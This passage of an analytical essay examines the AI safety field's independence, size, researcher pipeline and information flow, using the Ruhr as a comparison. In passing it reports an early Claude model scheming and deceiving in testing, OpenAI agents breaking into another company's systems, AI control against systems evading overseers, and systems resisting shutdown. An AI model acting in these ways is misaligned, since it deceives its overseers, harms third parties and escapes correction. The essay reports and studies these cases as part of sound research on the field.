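Evaluators could also find other customers. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* argues that banks, hospitals and software firms need people who can test and monitor AI systems. American banks already have to check the quantitative models they use, even those built by outside vendors. Its author works in this part of the industry and admits to some bias. The larger problem is that a bank wants to know whether its loan model treats applicants fairly, and it won't pay much to learn whether a frontier model would deceive its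 developers. An evaluator that moved to banking would therefore give up its purpose to survive, unlike a parts maker that found a new buyer and kept making parts.

### Pledges and legal duties

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company should see far more than those who receive a model a few weeks before release. They would also depend more on the company, especially if it chooses them, can dismiss them or must approve what they publish. Both pledges are voluntary, so the companies could withdraw them.

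A legal duty would be harder to withdraw, but lawmakers have mostly not required audits. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. The European Union's 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Later in September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor.

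A law requiring AI companies to hire auditors would give evaluators a market that no single company could shut down, but it wouldn't make them independent of the companies that hire them. American law already required Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to have outside auditors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting for the company, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Audit laws would do more to make evaluators independent if a regulator chose the evaluator, or if companies had to give access to any evaluator who met a published standard.

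### Unwelcome findings

Evaluators publish findings that embarrass the AI companies, which they would rarely do if they were already as tied as the Ruhr's suppliers were. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, which AI companies were then selling as time-savers. The trial is only modest evidence of independence, because METR needed no special access to run it.

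Apollo Research, a London non-profit, had special access when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It advised against releasing that version because of how often the model schemed and deceived. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model but had changed the model by then, so the finding harmed the company less than it might have.

METR's report of August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the view that evaluators are captive. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. METR investigated and published an unflattering account of their behavior, which it could hardly have written unless OpenAI had given it access to internal records. But the victim had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet and had something to gain from a credible outside account. The report would be stronger evidence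 of independence if METR had found a problem that nobody outside OpenAI knew about.

Published findings also don't show which tests evaluators never proposed because they expected a company to refuse. An evaluator could report honestly on every model it tested and still have let the companies choose its questions. Evaluators could make this easier to judge by publishing a list of the access they requested but didn't get.

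## What the field's small size changes

AI safety employs roughly 1,100 people worldwide, far too few to dominate a region as coal and steel dominated the Ruhr. The field's small size could help it, since people can keep up with new work and notice when an idea deserves more attention, but it also means that one person's choice of topic could skew an agenda with only three researchers.

### How many people there are

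The most detailed count comes from Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed the organizations he could find, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at each one's full-time equivalents (FTEs). This gave him 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations, and about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

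McAleese also fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. This growth rate is less reliable than his headcount, because he assumed that every organization has had its current number of staff since it was founded. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. He acknowledges that his figure of about 50 FTEs for 2015 is too high. Overestimating the early years lowers the calculated growth rate, so the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year.

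Readers of the post found both undercounts and overcounts. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The same researcher pointed out that the list misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. McAleese also listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and someone who works there thought only about a quarter of that was relevant. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising and inferred that the field has 50–100% more people than he counts. That inference is weak because part of the rise comes from his change of method, but his total is more likely to be too low than too high.

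China is probably the largest gap. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026, but Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* has a partial one from March. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched public sources and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counted only 85 at the first three. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because Glass.ai also counted people who protect users' mental health and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but would not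 give their own. Replacing McAleese's figure with Glass.ai's for these companies would raise the technical total to nearly 900.

The total depends heavily on where safety work ends and ordinary product work begins. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves as intended. AI companies would do much of this work anyway to make a usable product.

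Even with these corrections, the field is far smaller than the Ruhr's mining workforce was. In February 1958 the average Ruhr mine employed about 3,600 people, so even twice McAleese's total would not have staffed one average mine. The field therefore has no comparable block of votes and jobs to defend. A few people can also change what the field works on. Thirty researchers starting something new would shift 5% of the technical field, whereas 5% of the Ruhr's miners would have been more than 24,000 people.

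### Attention in large fields

Small size could also help because readers have time for unfamiliar ideas. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that established work is harder to displace when a field publishes many papers. Overloaded reviewers and readers judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to those papers, and an idea that fits none of them is less likely to be published.

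New ideas also interfere with one another. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall one at a time, a single grain occasionally starts an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall too fast, many small avalanches run into each other and none spreads far.

They tested the argument on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, which the Web of Science database sorts into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of new papers with the pattern of new citations. In subjects with 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. In subjects with 100,000 papers a year, it was 0.74.

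Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the subject's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the bottom half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. In the largest subjects, papers in the top 1% received about as many citations each year as the year before, while those just below received about 17% fewer each year.

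The study also used a disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

One measure of whether later authors cite a new paper in place of its sources compares the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references with the number that cite both. The score is above zero when the first number is larger. About 49% of papers scored above zero in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in subjects with 10,000 and 13% in subjects with 100,000.

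The index is seriously flawed because it depends on the length of reference lists. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that these lists have grown over the decades, sevenfold at *Nature* in 60 years. Longer lists raise C, which pushes D towards zero, and they make it more likely that a paper citing the new work also cites one of that work's references. In simulated citation networks, the decline in the index reversed once the lists stopped growing. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) finds that disruptive papers attract less attention in large fields, but it uses the same kind of index. The results on rankings and citation shares are better evidence because they don't depend on the index.

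Age is another possible explanation. A new field might explore widely, find a productive set of ideas and then grow because of them, in which case the settled canon would cause the growth. In a supplement, Chu and Evans concede that they can't rule this out directly. When they adjust for calendar year and compare each subject with itself, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. By that estimate a hundredfold increase adds 0.18, while the unadjusted gap between subjects with 1,000 and 100,000 papers is 0.49. Size still seems to matter, but much less than the unadjusted gap suggests.

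One of their checks suggests that crowding is the cause. As a field grew, the same scholars began to cite its most-cited papers more often, even if they had entered when it was small. The field's current size had a much stronger effect than its size when a scholar started. If this carries over to AI safety, learning to read widely in a small field won't be enough to keep today's researchers doing so as the field grows.

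A field can have a stable canon without stagnating, as Chu and Evans acknowledge. The most-cited article in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, and few people would say the subject has stood still.

Researchers presented 744 AI safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2025, based on a language model's sorting of titles and abstracts. Including preprints and workshop papers would raise the figure, but AI safety is probably still near the small end of the study's range. However, safety researchers also read and cite general machine learning papers, and those conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025. The study can't show whether a small specialty within a huge subject keeps the advantages of a small subject. Any protection AI safety gets from its size may also be temporary, because the number of safety papers at those conferences doubled between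 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

### Chance in small agendas

Small size could expose a field to accidents of timing. Suppose two agendas start with one researcher each, and each newcomer joins an agenda with probability equal to that agenda's current share of researchers. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a game in which a player draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

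The first newcomer is equally likely to join either agenda. If the first joins agenda A, A then has two of the three researchers, so the second joins A with probability 2/3. The chance that both join A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both join B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that one joins each.

The same holds for any number of newcomers. With n newcomers, each order in which k of them join A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability that exactly k newcomers join A, which is 1/(n + 1) whatever k is. In the long run, A's share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. It ends above 80% a fifth of the time and below 20% another fifth, so one of the two agendas ends up with more than 80% of the researchers 40% of the time, even if neither is better.

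Starting with more researchers makes this much less likely. If two agendas start with one researcher each, the first newcomer raises the share of the agenda they join from 50% to 67%. If they start with ten each, the first newcomer raises it only to 52%, and each later arrival moves it less. If each agenda starts with m researchers, the standard deviation of its final share is 1/(2√(2m + 1)).

| Researchers in each agenda at the start | Standard deviation of the final share | Chance that one agenda ends above 80% |
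| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 percentage points | 40% |
| 3 | 19 percentage points | 12% |
| 5 | 15 percentage points | 4% |
| 10 | 11 percentage points | 0.3% |

Many AI safety agendas are small enough for chance arrivals to matter. McAleese gives each technical organization one category, and 11 of his 17 active categories have 11 FTEs or fewer, about 60 people in total. This method undercounts some agendas, since large organizations work on several, but it suggests that most kinds of technical work depend on a handful of people. Interpretability and evaluations have at least 100 FTEs each, so chance arrivals would barely change the balance between them now, though both may owe some of their size to chance events when they were small.

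The model has several flaws, and the first is its rule that newcomers choose agendas in proportion to each agenda's size. If newcomers favour the larger agenda more strongly than that, for example in proportion to the square of its size, almost everyone will eventually work on one agenda, even if both start with ten researchers. If they favour it less strongly, the shares drift back towards half each. Nobody knows which rule AI safety researchers follow. Donors can also override the rule by funding work on a neglected agenda, or strengthen it by funding more of what already exists.

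Newcomers also look at results, and researchers, unlike balls in the urn, can leave. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, after disappointing results in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up most of its mathematical research and turned to advocacy. McAleese's list had ten FTEs for that research at the institute until 2024, and only eight remain in the same category elsewhere. Among conference papers, work on making models robust to deliberately misleading inputs led from 2020 to 2022 before interpretability overtook it, whereas an early lead like that in the urn would usually have lasted.

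### How many independent bets the field can make

Variety matters because nobody knows which line of work will prevent serious harm. The field's 67 technical organizations amount to fewer than 67 separate bets. Six of them employ about 35% of the technical FTEs on McAleese's list. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared staff shares of each organization, is 0.032, the same as for 31 equal-sized organizations. Some of the 67, such as the training programme MATS, exist mainly to train or host researchers.

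Organizations often pursue the same approach. *Methodology*, the notes to Arb Research's review, divides technical work into about 70 agendas, with the caveat that agendas and organizations overlap heavily. Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all work on control, the attempt to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers. Having five teams is better than having one because they can check each other's results, but all five will fail if control can't work.

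The agendas are also spread unevenly across the problems. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) website links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem that a capable system may resist shutdown or correction.

A hypothetical example shows how much overlap could matter. If each of 67 organizations had an independent 5% chance of finding something essential, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. If they fell into ten groups whose members succeed or fail together, and each group had a 5% chance, that would drop to about 40%. The true number of groups is unknown, and 40% is too pessimistic because a group of several teams should have a better chance than a single team. But adding a 68th organization to an existing group would raise the overall chance much less than starting an eleventh group.

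Counting organizations may also miss much of the field's variety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main machine learning conferences had a visible link to an established safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Authors without such links depend less on the field's usual donors and employers, so they may try approaches that insiders wouldn't. But many of their papers concern narrow faults in current models and may do little to prevent serious harm.

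The claim that small size protects the field is better supported than the claim that it exposes it. Chu and Evans give evidence from a very large set of papers that crowding makes established work harder to displace, though the effect shrinks after adjustment and may not apply to a specialty inside machine learning. The case for exposure rests on a model whose arithmetic is right but whose main assumption is probably wrong. On balance, small size is therefore a weak reason to expect less lock-in in AI safety than in the Ruhr. The exception is agendas with only a few people, where a single hire or departure can decide whether the work continues.

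## Young and mobile researchers

Many workers in declining cities stuck with their old trade because other employers had little use for their skills and the houses they owned were worth too little to pay for a home elsewhere. Safety researchers mostly face neither problem, and a large share of them are new to the field. But new people don't necessarily bring new ideas, especially if the people already there choose and train them.

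### Why workers stayed

Suppose a miner with twenty years' experience earns 30,000 marks a year underground and could earn 18,000 outside mining, because only mines pay for what he knows. He has reason to stay until his pay falls by 40%, and to support anyone who promises to keep the mine open. A miner in his second year might earn 20,000 underground, so he would lose little by leaving. If the young leave first, the remaining workers are older and have more to lose from change.

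Housing also kept people in place, though less obviously. *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2005) explains that a house takes months to build but stands for decades, so when a city loses jobs, its houses remain and their prices fall. If wages in the city drop by $5,000 a year compared with wages elsewhere, and rents drop by the same amount, the typical resident gains nothing by moving. The city then empties only as old houses wear out and nobody rebuilds them.

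Data on 321 American cities from 1970 to 2000 fit this account. Among shrinking cities, each extra 1% of residents lost in a decade was associated with a fall of about 1.8% in real house prices, while the matching rise among growing cities was only 0.23%. Cities that shrank in one decade also tended to keep shrinking at the same pace in the next. A modest new house cost about $98,000 to build in 2000 dollars, not counting land. In 1980 the typical house in places like Detroit and Buffalo was worth much less than that, so selling it would not have paid for a new house elsewhere.

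Cheap housing does more to keep some people in a declining city than others. An engineer who could earn far more in another city will leave even if the rent is low, while someone without a job gives up no wages by staying, or by moving in. Glaeser and Gyourko found that the share of college graduates fared worse in cities that shrank faster, and that this link nearly disappeared when they adjusted for house prices. Everyone in their model is free to move, so it is slightly misleading to call the people who stay "trapped". Low rents compensate people for living where there is little work, and many sensibly choose to live there.

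### What holds a safety researcher in place

Most technical safety researchers can use their skills elsewhere. Software companies pay well for programming and for experience with language models, and frontier AI companies often pay more than non-profits can. Policy specialists probably have fewer such offers.

Cheap housing doesn't keep them in place either. The field's roughly 1,100 people, spread over several cities, are too few to affect house prices, so a slump in AI safety would not make housing in Berkeley cheap. Glaeser and Gyourko point to coastal California as a place where prices rose much faster than population, which they attribute to limits on building. A researcher who loses a grant there has a strong reason to leave town or take the nearest well-paid job, which may well be at an AI company.

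Researchers' ages are hard to find, but their degrees roughly indicate career stage. The best data come from MATS, the field's main research fellowship, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 35–44% of applicants to the four cohorts before summer 2026 had a bachelor's as their highest degree, and 20–28% were at doctoral level. The same table puts only 8% of summer 2026 applicants at doctoral level, but that cohort's shares add up to 75%, so the figure is probably wrong. Applicants also differ from the people who end up in the field. Still, someone with a bachelor's degree and two years in interpretability has much less to lose by changing direction than a miner with twenty years underground.

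Immigration rules are probably the closest thing the field has to trapped labour. MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international. A researcher whose right to stay in a country depends on one employer can't simply resign to try an unfashionable idea, although the employer can still change its own agenda.

### How much of the field is new

If a field grows at a yearly rate g and nobody leaves, the share of its people who joined within the past t years is:

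1 − 1/(1 + g)^t

At McAleese's estimate of 21% annual growth in technical researchers, the field is 1.77 times as large as it was three years ago, so 44% of its people joined in that time. If a tenth of them leave each year and the field still grows by 21%, the share rises to 59%. Since the true growth rate is probably above 21%, both shares are more likely to be too low than too high.

Mining jobs in the Ruhr fell by about 5% a year on average between 1958 and 1998. Retirements and ordinary departures can account for much of a decline like that, so a mine could go years with little need to hire.

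Fast growth also leaves the field short of experience. At 21% annual growth, only 39% of researchers would have been in the field for five years or more, even if nobody left. If it takes about five years to become a good supervisor, each supervisor would have about 1.6 newer colleagues to supervise, or 2.7 at 30% growth.

### What happened when star scientists died

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea on 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their average age at death was 61.

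To define each star's field without relying on who cited or worked with whom, Azoulay and his co-authors took each paper on which the star was the senior author in the last five years of life and used an algorithm from a medical database to find papers on closely related topics. They treated each set of papers as one small field. They then compared the resulting 3,076 fields with 31,142 matched fields around papers by stars who were still alive. The matched papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the matched stars were within five years of each other in age.

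After a star's death, the number of papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the fall within five years. This increase was greatest among the most cited papers. Those in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase.

Most of the extra papers came from researchers who had done little or nothing in the field before, though few were beginners. They worked on the field's central questions but drew more on recent ideas and on outside research.

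Few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging a dominant figure was enough to deter outsiders. In line with this, papers by outsiders rose by about 13% in the fields of the more highly cited half of the stars and by about 4% in the fields of the other half.

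Former co-authors could also keep outsiders away after the death. Among the more eminent stars, the rise was smaller where co-authors sat on grant panels or received more of the field's funding. It was also smaller in fields whose papers were most alike or whose researchers mostly worked with one another. This evidence is weaker than the main result because several of the differences could be due to chance and the fields may have differed in other ways.

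The entrants did not publish more overall, so their papers in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions to build on. They decline to draw policy conclusions.

The study suggests that in AI safety, where newcomers learned to do research matters more than how young they are. The study's outsiders resemble someone who turns to AI safety after ten years in computer security, not a 23-year-old whose first research project is under a well-known safety researcher. The results may not carry over from the life sciences, and a field as young as AI safety may have fewer figures who intimidate outsiders. But its established researchers have more direct control over entry than most of the stars in the study did, because they pick the fellows and write the references that employers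 trust. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to have the advantage where research needs expensive equipment, which in AI safety belongs to the AI companies.

### Who chooses the newcomers

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or one in eighteen, received offers (MATS, 2026). Language models screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest against set criteria. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, whose rankings of their own applicants decided who got in.

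The scoring for experimental research favoured people already close to the field. Research skills made up half of the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants would otherwise score 8 out of 10 on everything, the one with relevant experience keeps the 8, while the one from a distant field drops to 6.4 before any mentor has looked at either. This is sensible because twelve weeks is a short time to learn a new subject, but it works against the kind of entrant who revived fields after a star's death.

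References have a similar effect. A reference from someone at an AI safety organization raised an applicant's chances more than any other type, but did little to help predict how well fellows later performed. Applications as a whole predicted performance poorly, explaining 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three recent cohorts. MATS therefore probably turns away many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

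Established researchers also screen the mentors. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to MATS to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had places for 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors and mentors select fellows. It generally accepted mentors who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and it took some with scores between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset the advisers' possible biases. One reader objected that MATS described its advisers only in aggregate and asked it to publish their names.

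There is also evidence that MATS is open to new ideas. Its summer 2026 cohort had about 100 mentors, so no single researcher trained many of the fellows. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS invited technical researchers with no machine learning experience and added a biosecurity track. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists agendas that fellows helped develop, including work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave much more widely. The fellows worked with established mentors, though, so the list doesn't show who came up with the agendas.

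MATS is also not the only way in, as the many conference papers by authors without visible links to the field's organizations suggest.

### Too few supervisors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The main problem they described was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can train only a few juniors well, so even organizations with money to hire look for people who need little supervision. They give the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a colleague they know. References from professors count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

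This makes it harder for outsiders to get a job. An experienced scientist from another subject may need less supervision than a new graduate, but nobody in AI safety can vouch for that person. MATS recommends that mentors write standard evaluations of their fellows, which would help only people who have done a fellowship.

Technical organizations mostly want researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Most people MATS interviewed expected researchers who start new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI tools take over routine work. That could make it considerably easier for the field to change direction, but it is only a forecast, and MATS has not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. The interviews also record the impressions of people MATS selected, and MATS has a stake in one of the conclusions, that fellowships play a crucial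 role in hiring.

### Where people go next

MATS reports 631 participants since late 2021 and says that 75% of its alumni now work in the field. In its earlier call for summer 2026, it put the share at about 80%. Both percentages are MATS's own, and its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) says that its understanding of its impact is "more qualitative than it should be".

A survey of MATS alumni from 2025 gives more detailed figures, but it can't show how many fellows joined frontier AI companies. MATS received 123 responses and analysed 106. Combining its figures for each cohort puts about 95% of these people at an AI safety organization and about 81% at a frontier AI company, which would mean at least three quarters were at both. The categories must overlap, perhaps because some companies count as both, or else they measure something other than current jobs. The commentary on the survey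 puts the share at safety organizations at 50–80% or more, which doesn't match its own table. Alumni also chose whether to respond, and those who had left the field were probably less likely to. MATS says elsewhere that more than 200 of those who finished before 2025 work at a group of organizations that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, but it doesn't give a number for each organization.

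In its call for summer 2026, MATS named eleven organizations that supplied mentors, and nine of them also appear on its list of places that have hired alumni. Many fellows therefore train under people from the same group of organizations where they later work.

Moves within such a set can reduce variety even if nobody changes their mind. For example, a field might have ten organizations of ten people, where everyone at one organization favours an unusual approach and nobody elsewhere does. If people change jobs at random for long enough, each organization ends up with about one supporter. The field still has ten supporters, but no organization has enough to form a team. In the Ruhr, by contrast, the problem was that too few people moved.

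Moves that create new organizations are different, and they are part of the reason Silicon Valley recovered from its crisis when Route 128 didn't. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Jesse Hoogland trained under a mentor who worked on deceptive AI, became interested in how models develop during training, and now runs Timaeus, which studies that question. Marius Hobbhahn had the same mentor and co-founded Apollo Research, whose tests for scheming are much closer to the mentor's subject, so there are fewer new directions than start-ups.

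Moving to a frontier AI company gives a researcher better access to models but probably narrows their choice of research questions. According to the MATS interviews, these companies also fill many of the jobs that put safety measures into products with engineers they already employ, who know their systems. These engineers may be the largest group of experienced people entering safety work from outside the field. They bring skills that safety researchers often lack, but they have learned to see safety from inside a company that needs to ship its models.

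## Online publishing and regional knowledge

People in industrial clusters never wrote down much of what they knew. An experienced steelworker could tell from the look of a furnace whether the metal was ready, and an apprentice learned this by working next to him. Firms kept other things to themselves, such as why an earlier design had failed, and this knowledge spread when an employee changed jobs or talked to a friend at another firm. Even patents, which anyone can read, had more influence nearby. In 1993 the economists Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson showed that American patents cited earlier ones from the same metropolitan area more often than the industry's geographic concentration alone would explain.

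Because this knowledge did not spread easily, regions in the same industry kept their own ways of working. This was bad for a region that became set in its ways but useful for everyone else. When Detroit was slow to make good small cars, buyers could turn to Japanese companies that had developed different methods.

AI safety researchers mostly produce text and code, which people can read anywhere on the day it comes out. Researchers in one city can easily learn what others are doing, so the field is unlikely to get stuck for lack of that knowledge. But if every group reads the same work and comes to think alike, the field may have no equivalent of the Japanese carmakers, who worked differently from Detroit's.

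### Where safety researchers publish

Safety researchers, like most people in machine learning, post papers on arXiv, a free online archive that does not require peer review. Many also write for LessWrong, a discussion forum, or for its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. AI companies and non-profits put reports on their own websites.

AI safety researchers publish online mainly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very long given the pace of frontier AI. Forum readers often respond quickly and in detail. Some researchers skip formal papers. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons they usually gave him. These included not knowing how to write a machine learning paper and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, a reason a Ruhr engineer could also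 have given.

Knowledge flows out of this system more easily than it flows in. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss the people there. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

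### What stays private

A published paper usually describes an experiment that worked, but someone at the next desk may also hear about the versions that failed. Authors often show colleagues drafts well before publication, some of which they never finish. People who share a building with the authors therefore hear about more research, and sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how large this advantage is.

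AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began to restrict what their staff could publish from about 2022, as they turned their research into products, according to Transformer. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look rather than whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

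These accounts come from people who have left one company, so they are weak evidence about other companies. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, although he suspects this is harder now.

Selective review does more damage than ordinary secrecy because it misleads readers about the evidence as a whole. Suppose a company's safety team runs 20 tests, and ten results are reassuring and ten are worrying. If reviewers clear all the reassuring results and four of the worrying ones, outsiders see 14 results, 71% of them reassuring. They can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the team ran. Moving to San Francisco would help them only a little, because employees who hear about the missing results usually must keep them confidential.

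### How sharing results can mislead a group

The best-known argument that a research community can share too much comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think best, so only the last two try the new one and produce evidence about it.

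Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials of it go badly. A bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so two bad results multiply them by 4/9. The most optimistic researcher's odds fall from 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46.

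All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so nobody will test the new one again. The chance of two bad results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own bad result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each researcher starts with a random belief, chooses a method, sees their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to, and updates that belief. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. He compared a cycle, in which researchers sit in a ring and see only their own results and those of their two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. He also tried a wheel, which is a cycle with one researcher linked to everybody.

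He ran each arrangement 10,000 times. For every group size he tried, groups arranged in a cycle found the better method most often and those in a complete network least often. But the complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

Zollman found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of up to six people. Among networks of six, the success rate ranged from a little over 80% to nearly 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Four of the five most reliable networks had only the minimum number of links needed to connect everyone. Zollman warns against taking the exact success rates too seriously, since they depend on how much better the new method is.

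Dense networks do worse because everyone sees the same unlucky results at once. Zollman compared a fully connected network of six people with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results from the new method, about four times as many people changed method in the fully connected network as in the other. When only one person was still using the new method, the fully connected network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it the next round.

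### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns Zollman's simulations with other settings. In his version, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrinks to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeds 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5% or more.

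Larger groups have the same effect, because their pooled results are less likely to mislead. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977, about a hundred times as long, and few people would wait that much longer to gain less than one percentage point.

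The cycle's advantage grew when researchers ran fewer trials in each round, since small samples mislead more often. The advantage therefore matters most in small groups with little data and nearly equal methods. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues point out, hiding results is an odd answer to a shortage of data. They prefer to have some stubborn researchers keep testing an unpromising method, or to require more evidence before anyone drops one. In their 2016 preprint, they called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract omits this phrase, and in the published text they say only that their results reduce confidence in the effect "to some degree".

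Other work mostly agrees that the difficulty of the problem matters. In the simulations behind *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), groups agreed on the wrong answer only in the complete network and only on harder problems. Experiments with people have sometimes found that less connected groups do better on hard searches. How people copy one another also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports that groups did best on complex tasks when members followed the majority in a small sample of others, and best on simple tasks when they copied the best performer. Zollman's review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), concludes that network structure and belief have no simple relationship. It adds that sparse networks take longer to reach agreement, and that some ways of preserving variety can polarize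 a community.

Zollman's effect is more likely when few people are testing a method and their data are poor. AI safety has more than a thousand people, but often only a handful are testing a particular method. Their data are also poor, because nobody can directly check whether a line of work has made future AI systems less dangerous.

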